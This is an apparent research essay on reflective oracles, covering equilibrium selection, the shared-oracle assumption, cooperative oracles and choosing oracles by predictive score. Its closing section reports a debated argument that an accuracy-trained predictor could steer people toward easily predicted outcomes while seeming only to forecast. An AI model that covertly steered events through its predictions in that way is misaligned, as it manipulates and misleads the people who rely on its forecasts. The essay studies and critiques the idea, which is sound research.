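Averaging the s = 0 and s = 1 oracles entry by entry does not give a reflective oracle. With the averaged table, each agent would hunt the stag with probability 1/2. This gives P(E = 1) = 3/8, so a reflective oracle would have to return 0 every time, but the averaged table returns 1 with probability 1/2. In the game, an agent whose partner hunts the stag half the time expects 1/2 from the stag and 3/4 from a hare, so it should never hunt the stag.

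As in the stag hunt, the average of any two different reflective oracles is never reflective. Let O and O′ be two such oracles, and find a query on which they return 1 with different probabilities x and x′. Let N be the machine that makes this query and outputs the answer. With the averaged table, N outputs 1 with probability (x + x′)/2. Now choose a rational threshold r that lies between x and x′ but is not the midpoint. One of the two oracles returns 1 on (N, r) and the other returns 0, so the averaged table returns 1 half the time. But a reflective oracle cannot randomise there, because (x + x′)/2 is not equal to r, so the average is not reflective. The same argument rules out every other weighted mixture, so the set of reflective oracles is not convex and contains no line segment.

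The strategies that a single program can play with different oracles need not form a convex set either. The forum post *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* gives a two-player example. Player A flips a fair coin. Player B queries the oracle about A at the threshold 1/2, and plays move 3 if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, B repeats the query, then plays move 1 on a second yes and move 2 on a no. The query is a tie, so the oracle may answer yes with any probability x, and B plays moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x.

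With x = 1/2, B plays its three moves with probabilities 25%, 25% and 50%, and with x = 1 it always plays move 1. The strategy halfway between these two has probabilities 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. To play move 1 with probability 62.5%, B needs an oracle with x ≈ 0.79, but with that oracle it plays the other two moves with probabilities of about 16.6% and 20.9%. So although x can be anything from 0 to 1, no value of it produces the halfway strategy.

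The hunters could also mix by tossing one public coin and using the s = 0 oracle for everything if it lands heads and the s = 1 oracle if it lands tails. They would hunt the stag together half the time and catch hares together the other half, averaging 7/8 each. This is a correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions in which no player gains by departing from its recommended action. A single reflective oracle cannot reproduce it, because the oracle answers the two agents' calls independently. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, draw the same contrast for games in general, where the correlated equilibria form a convex polytope while the Nash equilibria are a set of fixed points with a much more complicated shape.

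### A separate choice in every game

An oracle that answers the stag hunters' queries must also answer queries about the players of every other game, and its answers can select a different kind of equilibrium in each. Each game with a finite table of rational payoffs, written as agents in the way described above, has its own closed set of queries. Since a union of closed sets is closed, we can pick one equilibrium for every such game, fix the corresponding answers for all the games at once, and extend these answers to a full reflective oracle.

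Fallenstein and colleagues state their converse for one game at a time, but their theorems imply a stronger result. For any choice of one equilibrium in each of these games, there is a single reflective oracle that makes the agents in every game play the chosen equilibrium.

The function does not have to follow a sensible rule. It could pick the best equilibrium in every stag hunt, or the worst. It could switch from the stag to the hare when a hare's value drops from 3/4 to slightly less. If we number the stag hunts, the agents in the nth one could hunt the stag if and only if the nth ordinary program halts. There are uncountably many ways to choose between stag and hare in an infinite list of games, but only countably many oracles are limit-computable. Most of these functions therefore belong to oracles that no program can approximate, even in the limit.

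A reflective oracle can select only equilibria, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is always the better reply, the agents defect with every reflective oracle. Its selections are independent only for games whose world programs don't run the programs of agents in other games. If spectators bet on a stag hunt, for example, their world program runs the hunters' programs, so an oracle that makes the hunters choose the stag must also make the spectators bet on the stag.

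As soon as the idea appeared, a reader called cousin_it asked in the comments on *Topological truth predicates* whether different versions of the device correspond to different methods of equilibrium selection, and whether bargaining problems like the ultimatum game get "outsourced" to the oracle. Benya_Fallenstein agreed about the outsourcing but hesitated over the word "methods", because many different oracles produce the same equilibrium in a given game and differ only in their information about other things. Also, if two methods of selection lead to the same equilibrium, the oracle contains nothing to distinguish them.

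The second point is right about the reasons behind a choice, since an oracle records only the answers. But two methods that disagree about any of these games require different oracles, because an oracle includes a method's answer for every game.

The ultimatum game shows how much one entry in that list can matter. In a simple version, a proposer either splits $10 evenly or keeps $9 and offers $1. The responder decides in advance whether to accept any offer or refuse the low one. If the responder refuses an offer, both get nothing. In one equilibrium, the proposer keeps $9 and the responder accepts. In another, the responder would refuse the low offer, so the proposer splits the money evenly.

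In the even-split equilibrium, the proposer never makes the low offer, so accepting and refusing it are equally good for the responder, and the responder's query is a tie. Let t be the probability that the oracle makes the responder refuse. The proposer gets 5 dollars from the even split and expects 9(1 − t) from the low offer, so it prefers the even split whenever t is above 4/9. The responder therefore gets 5 dollars instead of 1 because of how the oracle breaks a tie about an offer that is never made.

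In all these examples, each player moves only once. For games with infinitely many rounds, Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct strategies that are best replies to each other. They describe the oracle as selecting a "commonly-known fixed point" of the players' beliefs about one another. These beliefs would be consistent at any fixed point, but the players all know which one is selected because they share the oracle.

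### One game, two encodings

An oracle answers queries about programs, and many programs can represent the same game. For example, we can write the stag hunt with its payoffs in a different order, or with an extra instruction that does nothing. The new machines E₁′ and E₂′ behave like E₁ and E₂ in every way that matters to the game, but they are different programs, so queries about them are separate entries in the table. Each pair has its own closed set of queries, so some reflective oracles make one pair of agents hunt the stag and the other pair catch hares, even though the game is the same.

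This can make agents miscoordinate even when they consult the same oracle. Suppose agent 1 runs O(E₁, 1/2) and models its partner as O(E₂, 1/2), while agent 2 runs O(E₂′, 1/2) and models agent 1 as O(E₁′, 1/2). Both agents have the payoffs right, and each models its partner as maximising expected utility. If the oracle picks the stag for E₁ and E₂ but hares for E₁′ and E₂′, agent 1 hunts the stag alone and gets nothing.

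The equilibrium theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that each agent's model contains the other agents' actual programs. Besides knowing the game and sharing an oracle, the agents must either encode the game the same way or share an oracle that treats their encodings alike. Such oracles exist, at least for games given as payoff tables, because some oracle realises a function that depends only on the payoffs, but the definition of reflectivity does not require an oracle to treat encodings alike.

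### Turning queries back into a game

Fallenstein and colleagues also give the reverse construction, which turns a set of queries into a game whose equilibria are reflective answers to those queries. According to *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria* (jessicata, 2015), which announced a draft of their paper, Taylor first argued for the equivalence in a forum comment.

The simplest attempt uses a game with one player for each query (M, p). The player's payoff is p for action 0 and, for action 1, the probability that M outputs 1 when the players' actions serve as the oracle's answers. A player that maximises its payoff then chooses 1 if this probability is above p, chooses 0 if it is below p, and is indifferent if the two are equal, as reflectivity requires.

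This attempt fails for the liar machine, which queries the oracle about itself. If the player chooses 1, that action serves as the oracle's answer, so the machine outputs 0 and the player earns nothing. Action 0 earns 1/2, so the player always chooses 0. But a reflective oracle must return 1 with probability 1/2 on this query. The attempt also fails for a machine that makes the same query twice, because the machine needs two independent answers and the player has only one action.

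Having other players supply the answers solves both problems. The construction applies to any set of n queries that is closed and bounded, meaning that no machine in the set ever makes more than some fixed number B of calls to the oracle. Each query gets one main player, B copy players and B auxiliary players, so the game has n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions. The main player's probability of choosing 1 is the oracle's answer to the query. Each copy player independently chooses 1 with the same probability as its main player, and the machines take their answers from the copies.

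The auxiliary players are there to keep the copies faithful. Each copy player is paired with one auxiliary player, and their payoffs are a variant of Matching Pennies:

- the copy player earns 1 if it chooses the same action as its auxiliary player, and 0 otherwise;
- the auxiliary player earns 1 if it chooses the same action as the main player while the copy player does not, and 0 otherwise.

Let q be the probability that the main player chooses 1, and c the probability that the copy player does. The auxiliary player expects c(1 − q) from action 0 and (1 − c)q from action 1, a difference of c − q. If c were greater than q, the auxiliary player would choose 0 for certain. The copy player would then also choose 0, making c = 0, which contradicts c > q. If c were less than q, both would choose 1 for certain, making c = 1, which contradicts c < q. So c = q at every equilibrium.

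The last step is to define the main players' payoffs. If a machine makes at most B calls, its probability of outputting 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's probabilities of answering 1. For example, if a machine makes the same query twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 1, that probability is x², where x is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query. For this term, action 1 has a payoff of 1 when two different copy players both choose 1, which happens with probability x². Doing the same for every term of the polynomial makes the expected payoff of action 1 equal to the machine's probability of outputting 1. Action 0 still has payoff p, so each main player's best replies are the reflective answers.

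For the liar machine, n and B are both 1, and the game has three players. The main player earns 1/2 for action 0. For action 1, it earns 1 if the copy player chooses 0 and nothing otherwise. The copy player chooses 1 with the same probability q as the main player, so action 1 earns the main player 1 − q on average. The only equilibrium is therefore q = 1/2, where both actions earn the same.

After the round trip, the two-player stag hunt becomes a ten-player game. Its two queries use machines that run the other agent twice, once for each action, so B is 2. The main players still have only the three solutions s = 0, 3/4 and 1. All three remain because the copies can always match their main players, while the auxiliary players choose whatever keeps the copies matched.

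For sets of this kind, the construction uses only Nash's theorem about finite games to prove that reflective answers exist, without the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can then be used to find the answers, though such algorithms can be slow. The equilibrium the algorithm finds determines the answers.

The conditions on the set exclude some simple machines. One machine picks a query at random from the list of all queries, asks the oracle that query, and halts. It always makes a single call, but no finite closed set contains a query about it. Another machine repeatedly queries the oracle and flips a coin until the coin lands heads. It halts with probability 1, but there is no limit on how many calls it may make. A full reflective oracle has to answer queries about both machines, so no game with finitely many players can represent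 the whole table.

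## Whether a shared oracle is a fair assumption

The theorem linking oracles to equilibria applies to agents that all consult the same oracle, but nothing in the agents' programs explains why they would. One view is that this is an ordinary idealisation that loses nothing, because classical game theory also leaves the choice of equilibrium open. The other is that assuming a shared oracle means assuming what a theory of equilibrium ought to explain.

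### The oracle as part of the world

Fallenstein and colleagues present their result as a foundation for classical game theory in a fairly narrow sense. It shows that game theory does not need to treat players specially, because agents that model each other as ordinary parts of the world still play an equilibrium.

In their setting, the agents share an oracle because it is part of the world's physics. The laws of physics are assumed to be computable by a machine with access to the agent's own oracle. Benya_Fallenstein had described the same idea in 2014, imagining a world whose laws allow people to build these oracles. The laws are random, and the oracle's table of probabilities is one of their parameters, like the speed of light, so two agents in such a world would share an oracle.

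Classical theory does not choose between equilibria either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes between using a solution concept to recommend what players should do and using it to predict what they will do. When a game has several equilibria, listing them neither recommends nor predicts a particular one. A reflective oracle at least determines one of them.

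In this sense, as Benya_Fallenstein told cousin_it, the question of which equilibrium the agents play "gets outsourced to the oracle". Fallenstein cautioned that oracles are not quite methods of selection, and did not claim that this answers the question.

In that post, Benya_Fallenstein also saw many reasons to doubt that Nash equilibria are a good model of real players, but valued them here because they avoid diagonalisation. Nor did Benya_Fallenstein intend the agents' defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a desirable feature. The argument for the idealisation was that it separates problems caused by limited computing power from those that would remain without any limit.

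The comparison with physics is imperfect, though, because the speed of light is one number, whereas a reflective oracle contains a separate choice for every finite game. If the oracle is a law of nature, then so are the fact that two hunters go after the stag and the probability that a responder would refuse an offer nobody makes. We would normally call these conventions and expect an account of how people came to have them.

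### The objection from within

Wyeth and colleagues rely on the shared oracle throughout their work but are much less comfortable with it. They ask whether their results could apply to people, and find part of the picture plausible. People should assume that others have roughly as much computing power as they do. Since that power is limited, any chain of reasoning about what you think I think must stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. But they call the assumption that all players use the same oracle "critical", and find it hard to see how anyone could justify it.

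The assumption of a shared oracle matters more to Wyeth and colleagues because they doubt that a Bayesian player whose strategy is private has any good reason to play an equilibrium. A player who has noticed that their opponent in Rock Paper Scissors usually picks rock would naturally pick paper, whereas the equilibrium strategy is to choose all three moves equally often. They explain equilibrium as the result of learning. Each player starts with a prior that covers every strategy computable with the oracle, including the strategies the other players actually use. The explanation works because the players' strategies and priors refer to the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria arise naturally only insofar as it is natural to give the players a common oracle.

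Other descriptions of this research are less careful. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre in Oxford, credited the agents in these models with reaching an equilibrium "by their own faculties (rather than by fiat or assumption)". The agents' expectations fit together because the agents are assumed to share an oracle, although each one works out its own best reply and nobody tells it to play an equilibrium. Later work has kept this assumption. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the agents are parts of the universes they try to predict, and the agents and the universes all query a single oracle.

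Wyeth and colleagues suggest three settings in which a shared oracle is easier to accept. They are most confident about an agent that predicts itself. Their example is Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its future actions instead of planning them, much as it predicts its environment. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming its later actions will follow its predictions. The same agent holds both the model of itself and the model of the environment, so it makes sense for both models to use one oracle. The real environment need not contain an oracle, provided the agent can represent that environment using its own oracle.

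The other two settings, which they offer more speculatively, are subagents within one mind and members of a common culture. The case for subagents seems fairly good to me in principle, if all parts of a mind use a single predictive faculty.

A common culture is a harder case, because its members have separate minds and can share only what they have learned from each other or from the same events. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026) describes the account that the philosopher David Lewis gave of a similar problem in *Convention*. On this account, people's expectations about each other's expectations depend on their inductive standards and on a shared witness, such as an event they all observed. A precedent can serve as the witness. If everyone saw the hunters go after the stag last year and drew the same lesson from it, they can expect the same this year.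 But such a culture would settle only the games that its precedents bear on, whereas a reflective oracle settles all games, including those nobody has played.

### What players have to know

Epistemic game theory, which studies how players' choices depend on their beliefs about each other, starts from a picture of agents much like that of Fallenstein and colleagues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who treats other agents' acts, like natural disasters, as "just facts about an uncertain world". But players can be wrong about such facts, so further conditions are needed to guarantee that rational players reach an equilibrium.

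Aumann and Brandenburger give the best-known conditions in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995). They call a player rational if it maximises expected utility given its beliefs, and say that a player knows something if it assigns that thing probability 1. Something is mutually known if every player knows it, and commonly known if, in addition, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end.

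If every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best reply to what the others actually do. No player has to know that the others are rational. The same holds for players who deliberately randomise, provided they know each other's probabilities.

In their two theorems, each player picks a definite action rather than randomising, and a mixed strategy represents the other players' uncertainty about that action. A player's conjecture is its probability distribution over the actions of all the others.

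- **Two players:** if the payoffs, the players' rationality and their conjectures are mutually known, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.
- **Three or more players:** suppose the payoffs and the players' rationality are mutually known, the conjectures are commonly known, and the players have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information does. Then all the others have the same conjecture about each player, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

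The proof for two players, Rowena and Colin, is short. Colin knows Rowena's payoffs, what she expects of him, and that she is rational, so any action he thinks she might choose must be a best reply to her conjecture about him. The same is true of any action Rowena thinks Colin might choose. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, so the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

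An example with a third player, Matt, shows why games with more than two players also need a common prior to guarantee equilibrium. Rowena and Colin play Matching Pennies, while Matt chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if their pennies match and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, the pennies match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the sure payoff. If Matt instead thinks that each penny is equally likely to be heads or tails but that the two match three times out of four, the bet is worth 2.25 to him and he takes it. Everyone is rational, all the conjectures are commonly known, and everyone agrees on the probabilities of each player's choices, yet this is not an equilibrium. The players have no common prior, since Matt expects a correlation that Rowena and Colin do not.

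### Correct conjectures and common knowledge

The agents that use a reflective oracle randomise, so the simple observation fits them better than either theorem. Each agent's program makes it rational and contains its payoffs. The shared oracle supplies the remaining condition, knowledge of the others' strategies. An agent's model runs the other agents' programs with the same oracle they use, so actions have the same probabilities in the model as in the world. The agent doesn't have to know that the other programs maximise anything. It would reply just as well, for example, to a machine that always plays heads.

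The shared oracle also rules out Matt's mistake. If Matt were an agent of this kind, his model would run Rowena's and Colin's programs with independent calls to the oracle, and the pennies would match half the time. Every other agent's model would give the same probabilities. Aumann and Brandenburger mention a version of their result that assumes this agreement and independence outright and needs neither a common prior nor common knowledge, however many players there are. They considered it of limited interest, partly because they found independence a dubious assumption. With a reflective oracle, agreement and independence come from how the theorist sets up the oracle.

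Correct conjectures about each other's actions are enough for an equilibrium, even when the players are wrong about each other's beliefs. Suppose each stag hunter models the other as a simple machine that always hunts the stag. The formula gives P(E = 1) = 5/8 for both, so both hunt the stag with any reflective oracle. They are in equilibrium because each correctly predicts what the other does, though each is wrong about why the other does it, since it takes its partner for a machine with no expectations.

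Agents whose models contain each other's real programs have access to much more. The first hunter can find its partner's probability of hunting the stag, s₂, to any precision by binary search. It can also see from the partner's program that the partner's model contains the first hunter's program, and so work out that the partner expects it to hunt the stag with probability s₁. The partner, in turn, expects the first hunter to expect s₂. Every further level of expectation gives s₁ or s₂ again, because all the levels refer to the same programs and the same oracle.

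A theorist could therefore describe the hunters as having common knowledge of their conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger use a similar description to prove a converse to their theorems. Given any equilibrium, they construct a model of the players' beliefs in which, in every state, each player expects the others to follow their equilibrium strategies. The conjectures are commonly known because they are the same in every state. As with reflective oracles, the construction works for every equilibrium and gives no reason to prefer one.

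The hunters' common knowledge has the same origin. The oracle makes their conjectures correct, and the theorist makes those conjectures common knowledge by giving everyone the same oracle. Agents can query what a machine does with the shared oracle, but not which oracle another agent uses. They never consider the possibility that their oracles differ, so they need no evidence against it.

Aumann and Brandenburger would object to building so much into the framework. Both had earlier written that the players must have common knowledge of the model itself, but they withdrew that claim in 1995. Their models of belief are only a language for describing what players do and think, and it works without anything about the real world being common knowledge. A reflective oracle is more than such a language, because its table already contains the equilibrium the agents will play.

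### Representing equilibrium and explaining it

The two views differ mainly over what the mathematics is for. If the aim is to represent equilibrium play, a shared oracle is a fair assumption. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do, so a model of equilibrium needs some way to make the players' expectations correct. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that programs can have correct expectations about each other, which was not obvious given the paradoxes of self-prediction.

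If the aim is to explain why agents play an equilibrium, assuming a shared oracle is too strong, because it gives the agents the correct expectations that needed explaining. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their condition to self-ratification, an idea from decision theory. An action ratifies itself if it still looks best after the agent considers what choosing it reveals. In Matching Pennies against a good predictor, choosing heads fails this test because it is a sign that the opponent has foreseen it and will play tails, while tossing a coin passes. But in the stag hunt, hunting the stag and catching a hare both pass if the hunters predict each other accurately. Self-ratification can therefore show why the hunters have no reason to leave an equilibrium, but not how they reached it.

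It would be unfair to judge the epistemic conditions as a finished explanation, since Aumann and Brandenburger describe their approach as 'Not "why," not "should," just what.' They do give an example of how one player might come to know another's conjecture. A woman buying a car knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows what those statistics are, so she knows what he expects of her. They warn against making too much of the story, but it does show where her knowledge comes from.

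Nothing comparable explains why two strangers would share a reflective oracle, and they may prefer different ones. In the ultimatum game, the proposer does better with an oracle that lets it keep $9, and the responder does better with one that leads to an even split. Both oracles are reflective, so the definition gives neither player a reason to accept the other's choice.

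## Choosing the oracle by a principle

If the definition of a reflective oracle included a rule for choosing one, the proposer and the responder would have nothing to dispute. A simple rule for the stag hunt is to choose the oracle that makes both hunters better off. But every game and every program uses the same oracle, so the rule has to make sense for all of them together, including programs with opposite aims.

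### The oracle that is best for the players

Scott Garrabrant proposed a rule of this kind in *Cooperative Oracles: Introduction* (2017), the first in a series of forum posts on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. A cooperative oracle is, roughly, a reflective oracle whose outcomes are Pareto optimal for the programs involved in them. Each program comes with a utility function, which might be written as a comment in its source code. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative raises one program's utility without lowering another's.

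The simplest players we can apply this rule to are the agents in the equilibrium theorem, which predict everyone else exactly and then take the action with the highest payoff. The forum work calls their algorithm "shortsighted best response". With these players, the available outcomes are the game's Nash equilibria, so in the stag hunt a cooperative oracle makes both agents hunt the stag.

Ordinary Pareto optimality rules out no oracle when it is applied to all programs at once. For every program with a utility function, another has the negative of that function, so any change that helps one hurts the other. For example, shorter sentences would help two prisoners but hurt a jailer who wants long ones, even if the jailer has no move to make.

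The remedy in *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* (2017) is to ignore spectators. A player depends on another if its strategy or its utility refers to the other's action, directly or through a chain of other players. An oracle O′ is a stratified Pareto improvement on O for player i if:

- player i is better off with O′;
- every player that i depends on is at least as well off;
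- every player that does not depend on i is exactly as well off.

These conditions allow an improvement for i to harm a player who depends on i, as long as i does not depend on that player, so the jailer cannot block it. Under the last condition, a better outcome in a stag hunt does not count as an improvement if it comes with a worse outcome in an unrelated game. An outcome is stratified Pareto optimal if no player has such an improvement.

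With finitely many players, some outcome always passes this test. The proof starts with a group of players who depend only on each other and selects for them a Pareto-optimal outcome among those consistent with their strategies. It then treats their actions as fixed and repeats this with the remaining players.

This procedure can fail when there are infinitely many players in a chain. Suppose there is one player for every integer, positive and negative, and each wants its own probability of outputting 1 to be as high as possible. A player whose predecessor has probability zero may choose any probability, and every other player must use half its predecessor's. In any consistent outcome, all the players far enough back have probability zero. We can raise one of them to 1, which affects only the players after it, and there is always an earlier player to raise next. So no outcome is optimal.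 Garrabrant settles for almost optimal outcomes, which are, for each player, limits of outcomes optimal for that player. The outcome in which everyone has probability zero qualifies, because we can approach it by moving the first player with nonzero probability further and further back.

### From strategies to oracles

These proofs concern the players' strategies. An oracle is a much larger object, but the existence argument carries over, at least in outline. Some reflective oracle is almost stratified Pareto optimal for every player, and fully so for players in finite groups whose chains of dependence end, which includes the players in any ordinary game.

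The difficulty arises when we start from a particular optimal point and look for an oracle that makes the players play it. The proofs about strategies allow a player to have a convex set of acceptable replies. In Matching Pennies, for instance, a player facing a fair coin accepts any mixture of heads and tails. A program running with a particular oracle has only one reply, so we have to explain where the set comes from. It could come from programs that never halt, whose completions are free, but it is odd to describe a player who plays heads half the time as one who never makes a move. It could also come from the choice of oracle, but then the set need not be convex. We saw this with the program that makes the same tied query twice, which cannot play the strategy halfway between two that it can play.

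The theorem that links the two settings therefore assumes that every player's strategy varies continuously with the others' probabilities. This excludes shortsighted best response, the algorithm we started with. In Matching Pennies, the assumption would make a player shift steeply but continuously from one move to the other when the opponent's probability is near 1/2, whereas best response would leave the player free to mix at exactly 1/2.

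Those agents don't need the theorem, because the earlier construction gives an oracle for every equilibrium. The set of Nash equilibria of a finite game is closed and bounded, so one of them has the highest total payoff, and no other equilibrium is a Pareto improvement on it. A single oracle can realise any choice of equilibria across all finite games with rational payoffs, so some reflective oracle selects such a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in every one of them.

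A more serious weakness is that dependence is all or nothing. In the comments on the stratified rule, a reader proposed a case where the spectator must give 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility to one prisoner or the other and may choose which, so that everyone depends on everyone. If the payoffs still add up to zero, every consistent outcome is optimal again, although the prisoners would be sensible to ignore so small a gift. Garrabrant accepted the objection but had no solution, and when asked about the series years later, had no plans to return to the subject.

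### What the choice of oracle cannot change

A cooperative oracle can only select among outcomes that are consistent with the players' programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (2017), cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, their expected payoffs are 2q − p and 2p − q. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game. Agents that play their best reply therefore get 0 each even with a cooperative oracle, though they would each get 1 if both cooperated.

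To get cooperation, we have to replace the maximisers with agents that imitate each other. Suppose each cooperates with exactly the probability that the other does. Each can do this without simulating the other, by using the oracle to find the other's probability by binary search and then tossing a coin with that bias. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is now consistent, so the choice of oracle decides the outcome, and a cooperative oracle selects probability 1.

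Cooperation between imitators is also fragile. If one imitator's probability of cooperating is below the other's by any fixed margin, however small, the only consistent outcome is that both defect. An imitator and an agent that plays its best reply also end up defecting against each other. Against a program that always cooperates, an imitator cooperates fully and so misses the higher payoff it would get by defecting.

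*Nonexploited Bargaining* generalises from imitators to players who each specify a set of outcomes in which they don't consider themselves exploited. Provided these sets come from replies that satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, they always overlap, and the procedure picks a Pareto-optimal point in the overlap. For example, suppose each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always does, for payoffs of 1.1 and 0.8. To defend this claim, each lets the other have at most 0.8, less a tenth of any shortfall in its own 1.1. The claims are incompatible. When both limits bind, both players receive the same payoff u, where

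u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u).

This gives u = 23/30, about 0.77, and both cooperate with that probability. Because they disagree about fairness, each loses some, but not all, of the gain from cooperating.

The procedure does not always give a single answer. Suppose one player always cooperates and the second objects only to cooperating more than the first. Any level of cooperation by the second player is then consistent, and each increase helps the first player and hurts the second. Every level is therefore Pareto optimal, and the procedure chooses one arbitrarily. The ultimatum game has the same problem. The even split and the $9 offer are both Pareto optimal, so the procedure does not settle the dispute between the proposer and the responder.

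### Classical rules for choosing an equilibrium

Game theorists have proposed sharper rules for the same choice. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten compare equilibria by payoff dominance and risk dominance. In a game with two players and two pure equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by deviating while the other did not. In the stag hunt, a hunter loses 1/4 by switching to hares while the other hunts the stag, and 3/4 by switching to the stag while the other catches hares. The products are 1/16 for the stag and 9/16 for hares, so catching hares is risk-dominant, although hunting the stag is payoff-dominant.

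Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance when the two conflict, but Harsanyi dropped that priority in a 1995 theory. I think a shared oracle favours the earlier view. Risk dominance is a response to doubt about what the partner will do, and agents who share an oracle have no such doubt, because each can find the other's action probabilities to any precision. They would have that doubt only if they might be using different oracles.

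Their theory also requires that the solution not depend on the names of the players or their actions, which can leave the players worse off. In the game where A and B both win if they choose differently, the two equilibria in which they always win differ only in which player takes which action. A rule that ignores names can't pick either, so it has to pick the equilibrium in which both toss coins and win half the time.

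Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people solve such problems by paying attention to names. He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place, and most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. The booth is a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons that a table of payoffs doesn't include. For A and B, the closest thing to a focal point is the order of queries in Leike and colleagues' search. If the search tries lower values first, this order makes the machine listed first output 0. A and B would then get their best outcome, but only if everyone lists programs in the same order.

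### Choosing by predictive score

Another natural idea is to choose the oracle whose predictions are most accurate. Log loss, a standard measure of accuracy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Take the machine M = O(M, 1/2), which does whatever the oracle predicts. The solutions P(M = 1) = 0 and P(M = 1) = 1 have a log loss of 0, and the solution P(M = 1) = 1/2 has an expected log loss of ln 2, about 0.69. All three forecasts are correct, but M is harder to predict in the last case because its output is random.

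So the score rules out the coin flip but leaves 0 and 1 tied. In the stag hunt, it rules out the mixed equilibrium for the same reason, but the stag and hare equilibria tie because the hunters are perfectly predictable in both.

The score can also favour an oracle that leaves every player worse off. Suppose two friends can each stay at home or come out to play Matching Pennies, choosing heads or tails. If either stays at home, both get 0.1. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. Both staying at home is an equilibrium, because neither can start a game alone. In another equilibrium, both come out and choose heads or tails at random, and each gets 1/2 on average. The score favours the oracle that keeps them at home, because they are easier to predict there.

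A score for a whole oracle also needs weights, because infinitely many machines toss fair coins whatever the oracle does, which makes the unweighted total infinite. The weights can then determine which oracle is chosen. Suppose one machine tosses a fair coin if M outputs 0 and outputs 0 otherwise, while a second outputs 0 if M outputs 0 and tosses a fair coin otherwise. Whichever output the oracle gives M, one of these machines is predictable and the other is random. The oracle that makes the more heavily weighted machine predictable gets the better score.

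We must also score only oracles that are already reflective, because a false forecast can score better than a correct one. Suppose an event happens with probability 0.4 + 0.5p when a forecaster announces probability p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.8, with an expected log loss of 0.50. Announcing 0.9 makes the true probability 0.85, so the forecast is wrong, but its expected loss is lower, at 0.43. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves a general impossibility result about forecasts that influence their own outcomes. The usual scoring rules fail to elicit a correct forecast even when one exists.

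### Whether a score would select the oracle

The forum post *predictors as agents* raised the possibility that a score might select the oracle without anyone intending it. If we train a powerful predictor for accuracy and people act on its predictions, an accurate prediction must remain true after people hear it. Many predictions may meet this condition. The post argued that the predictor would output the one on which it scores best, and so would steer events while appearing only to forecast them. In its example, Bob suspects a colleague, Alice, and consults the predictor. If it forecasts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, they reconcile. Either forecast would come true, and the predictor would give the one whose outcome was easier to predict.

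A commenter replied that the definition of a reflective oracle involves no score, and that natural ways of finding one needn't minimise a score either. The reply used a machine that queries the oracle about itself at the threshold 0.3, outputs 1 with probability 0.9 if the answer is yes, and outputs 0 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.9x. There are three solutions:

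| x | P(M = 1) | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

The commenter's procedure starts at x = 1/2 and simulates the machine a million times. About 45% of the runs output 1, which is above the threshold, so the correct answer for those data is yes. The procedure then moves x one per cent of the way towards 1. After many repetitions x is very close to 1, although x = 0 has a lower loss. x also approaches 1 from any starting point clearly above 1/3, and it approaches 0 from any starting point clearly below 1/3. The starting point therefore determines the oracle, and the score has no effect on the choice.

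The post's author at first answered that training would still favour a model whose internal method of finding solutions scored well, but later added a note calling the original argument wrong. If a model gives one future 70% and another 30%, they will come about in those proportions. Its forecasts therefore already match the data, and training doesn't push the weight towards the easier future. The simpler future might still get more weight because the model learns it more easily. The same discussion also acknowledged that a method which tries many settings at random and keeps the most accurate one would still favour predictable futures.

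The conflict is clearer when the forecaster does aim for a good score. According to Hudson, an expert who advises a decision-maker on the likely results of each option and optimises for accuracy has an incentive to push for the more predictable option. Hudson proves that making several experts compete in a zero-sum contest removes this incentive. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider a trusted system that predicts the stock market, and whose forecast might come true whether it predicts a rise or a fall. They note that we would like it to choose the forecast that is better for people, but someone would then have to specify what is better, and a system that only answered questions was supposed to avoid that. They would prefer a predictor that ignores the effects of its own forecasts.

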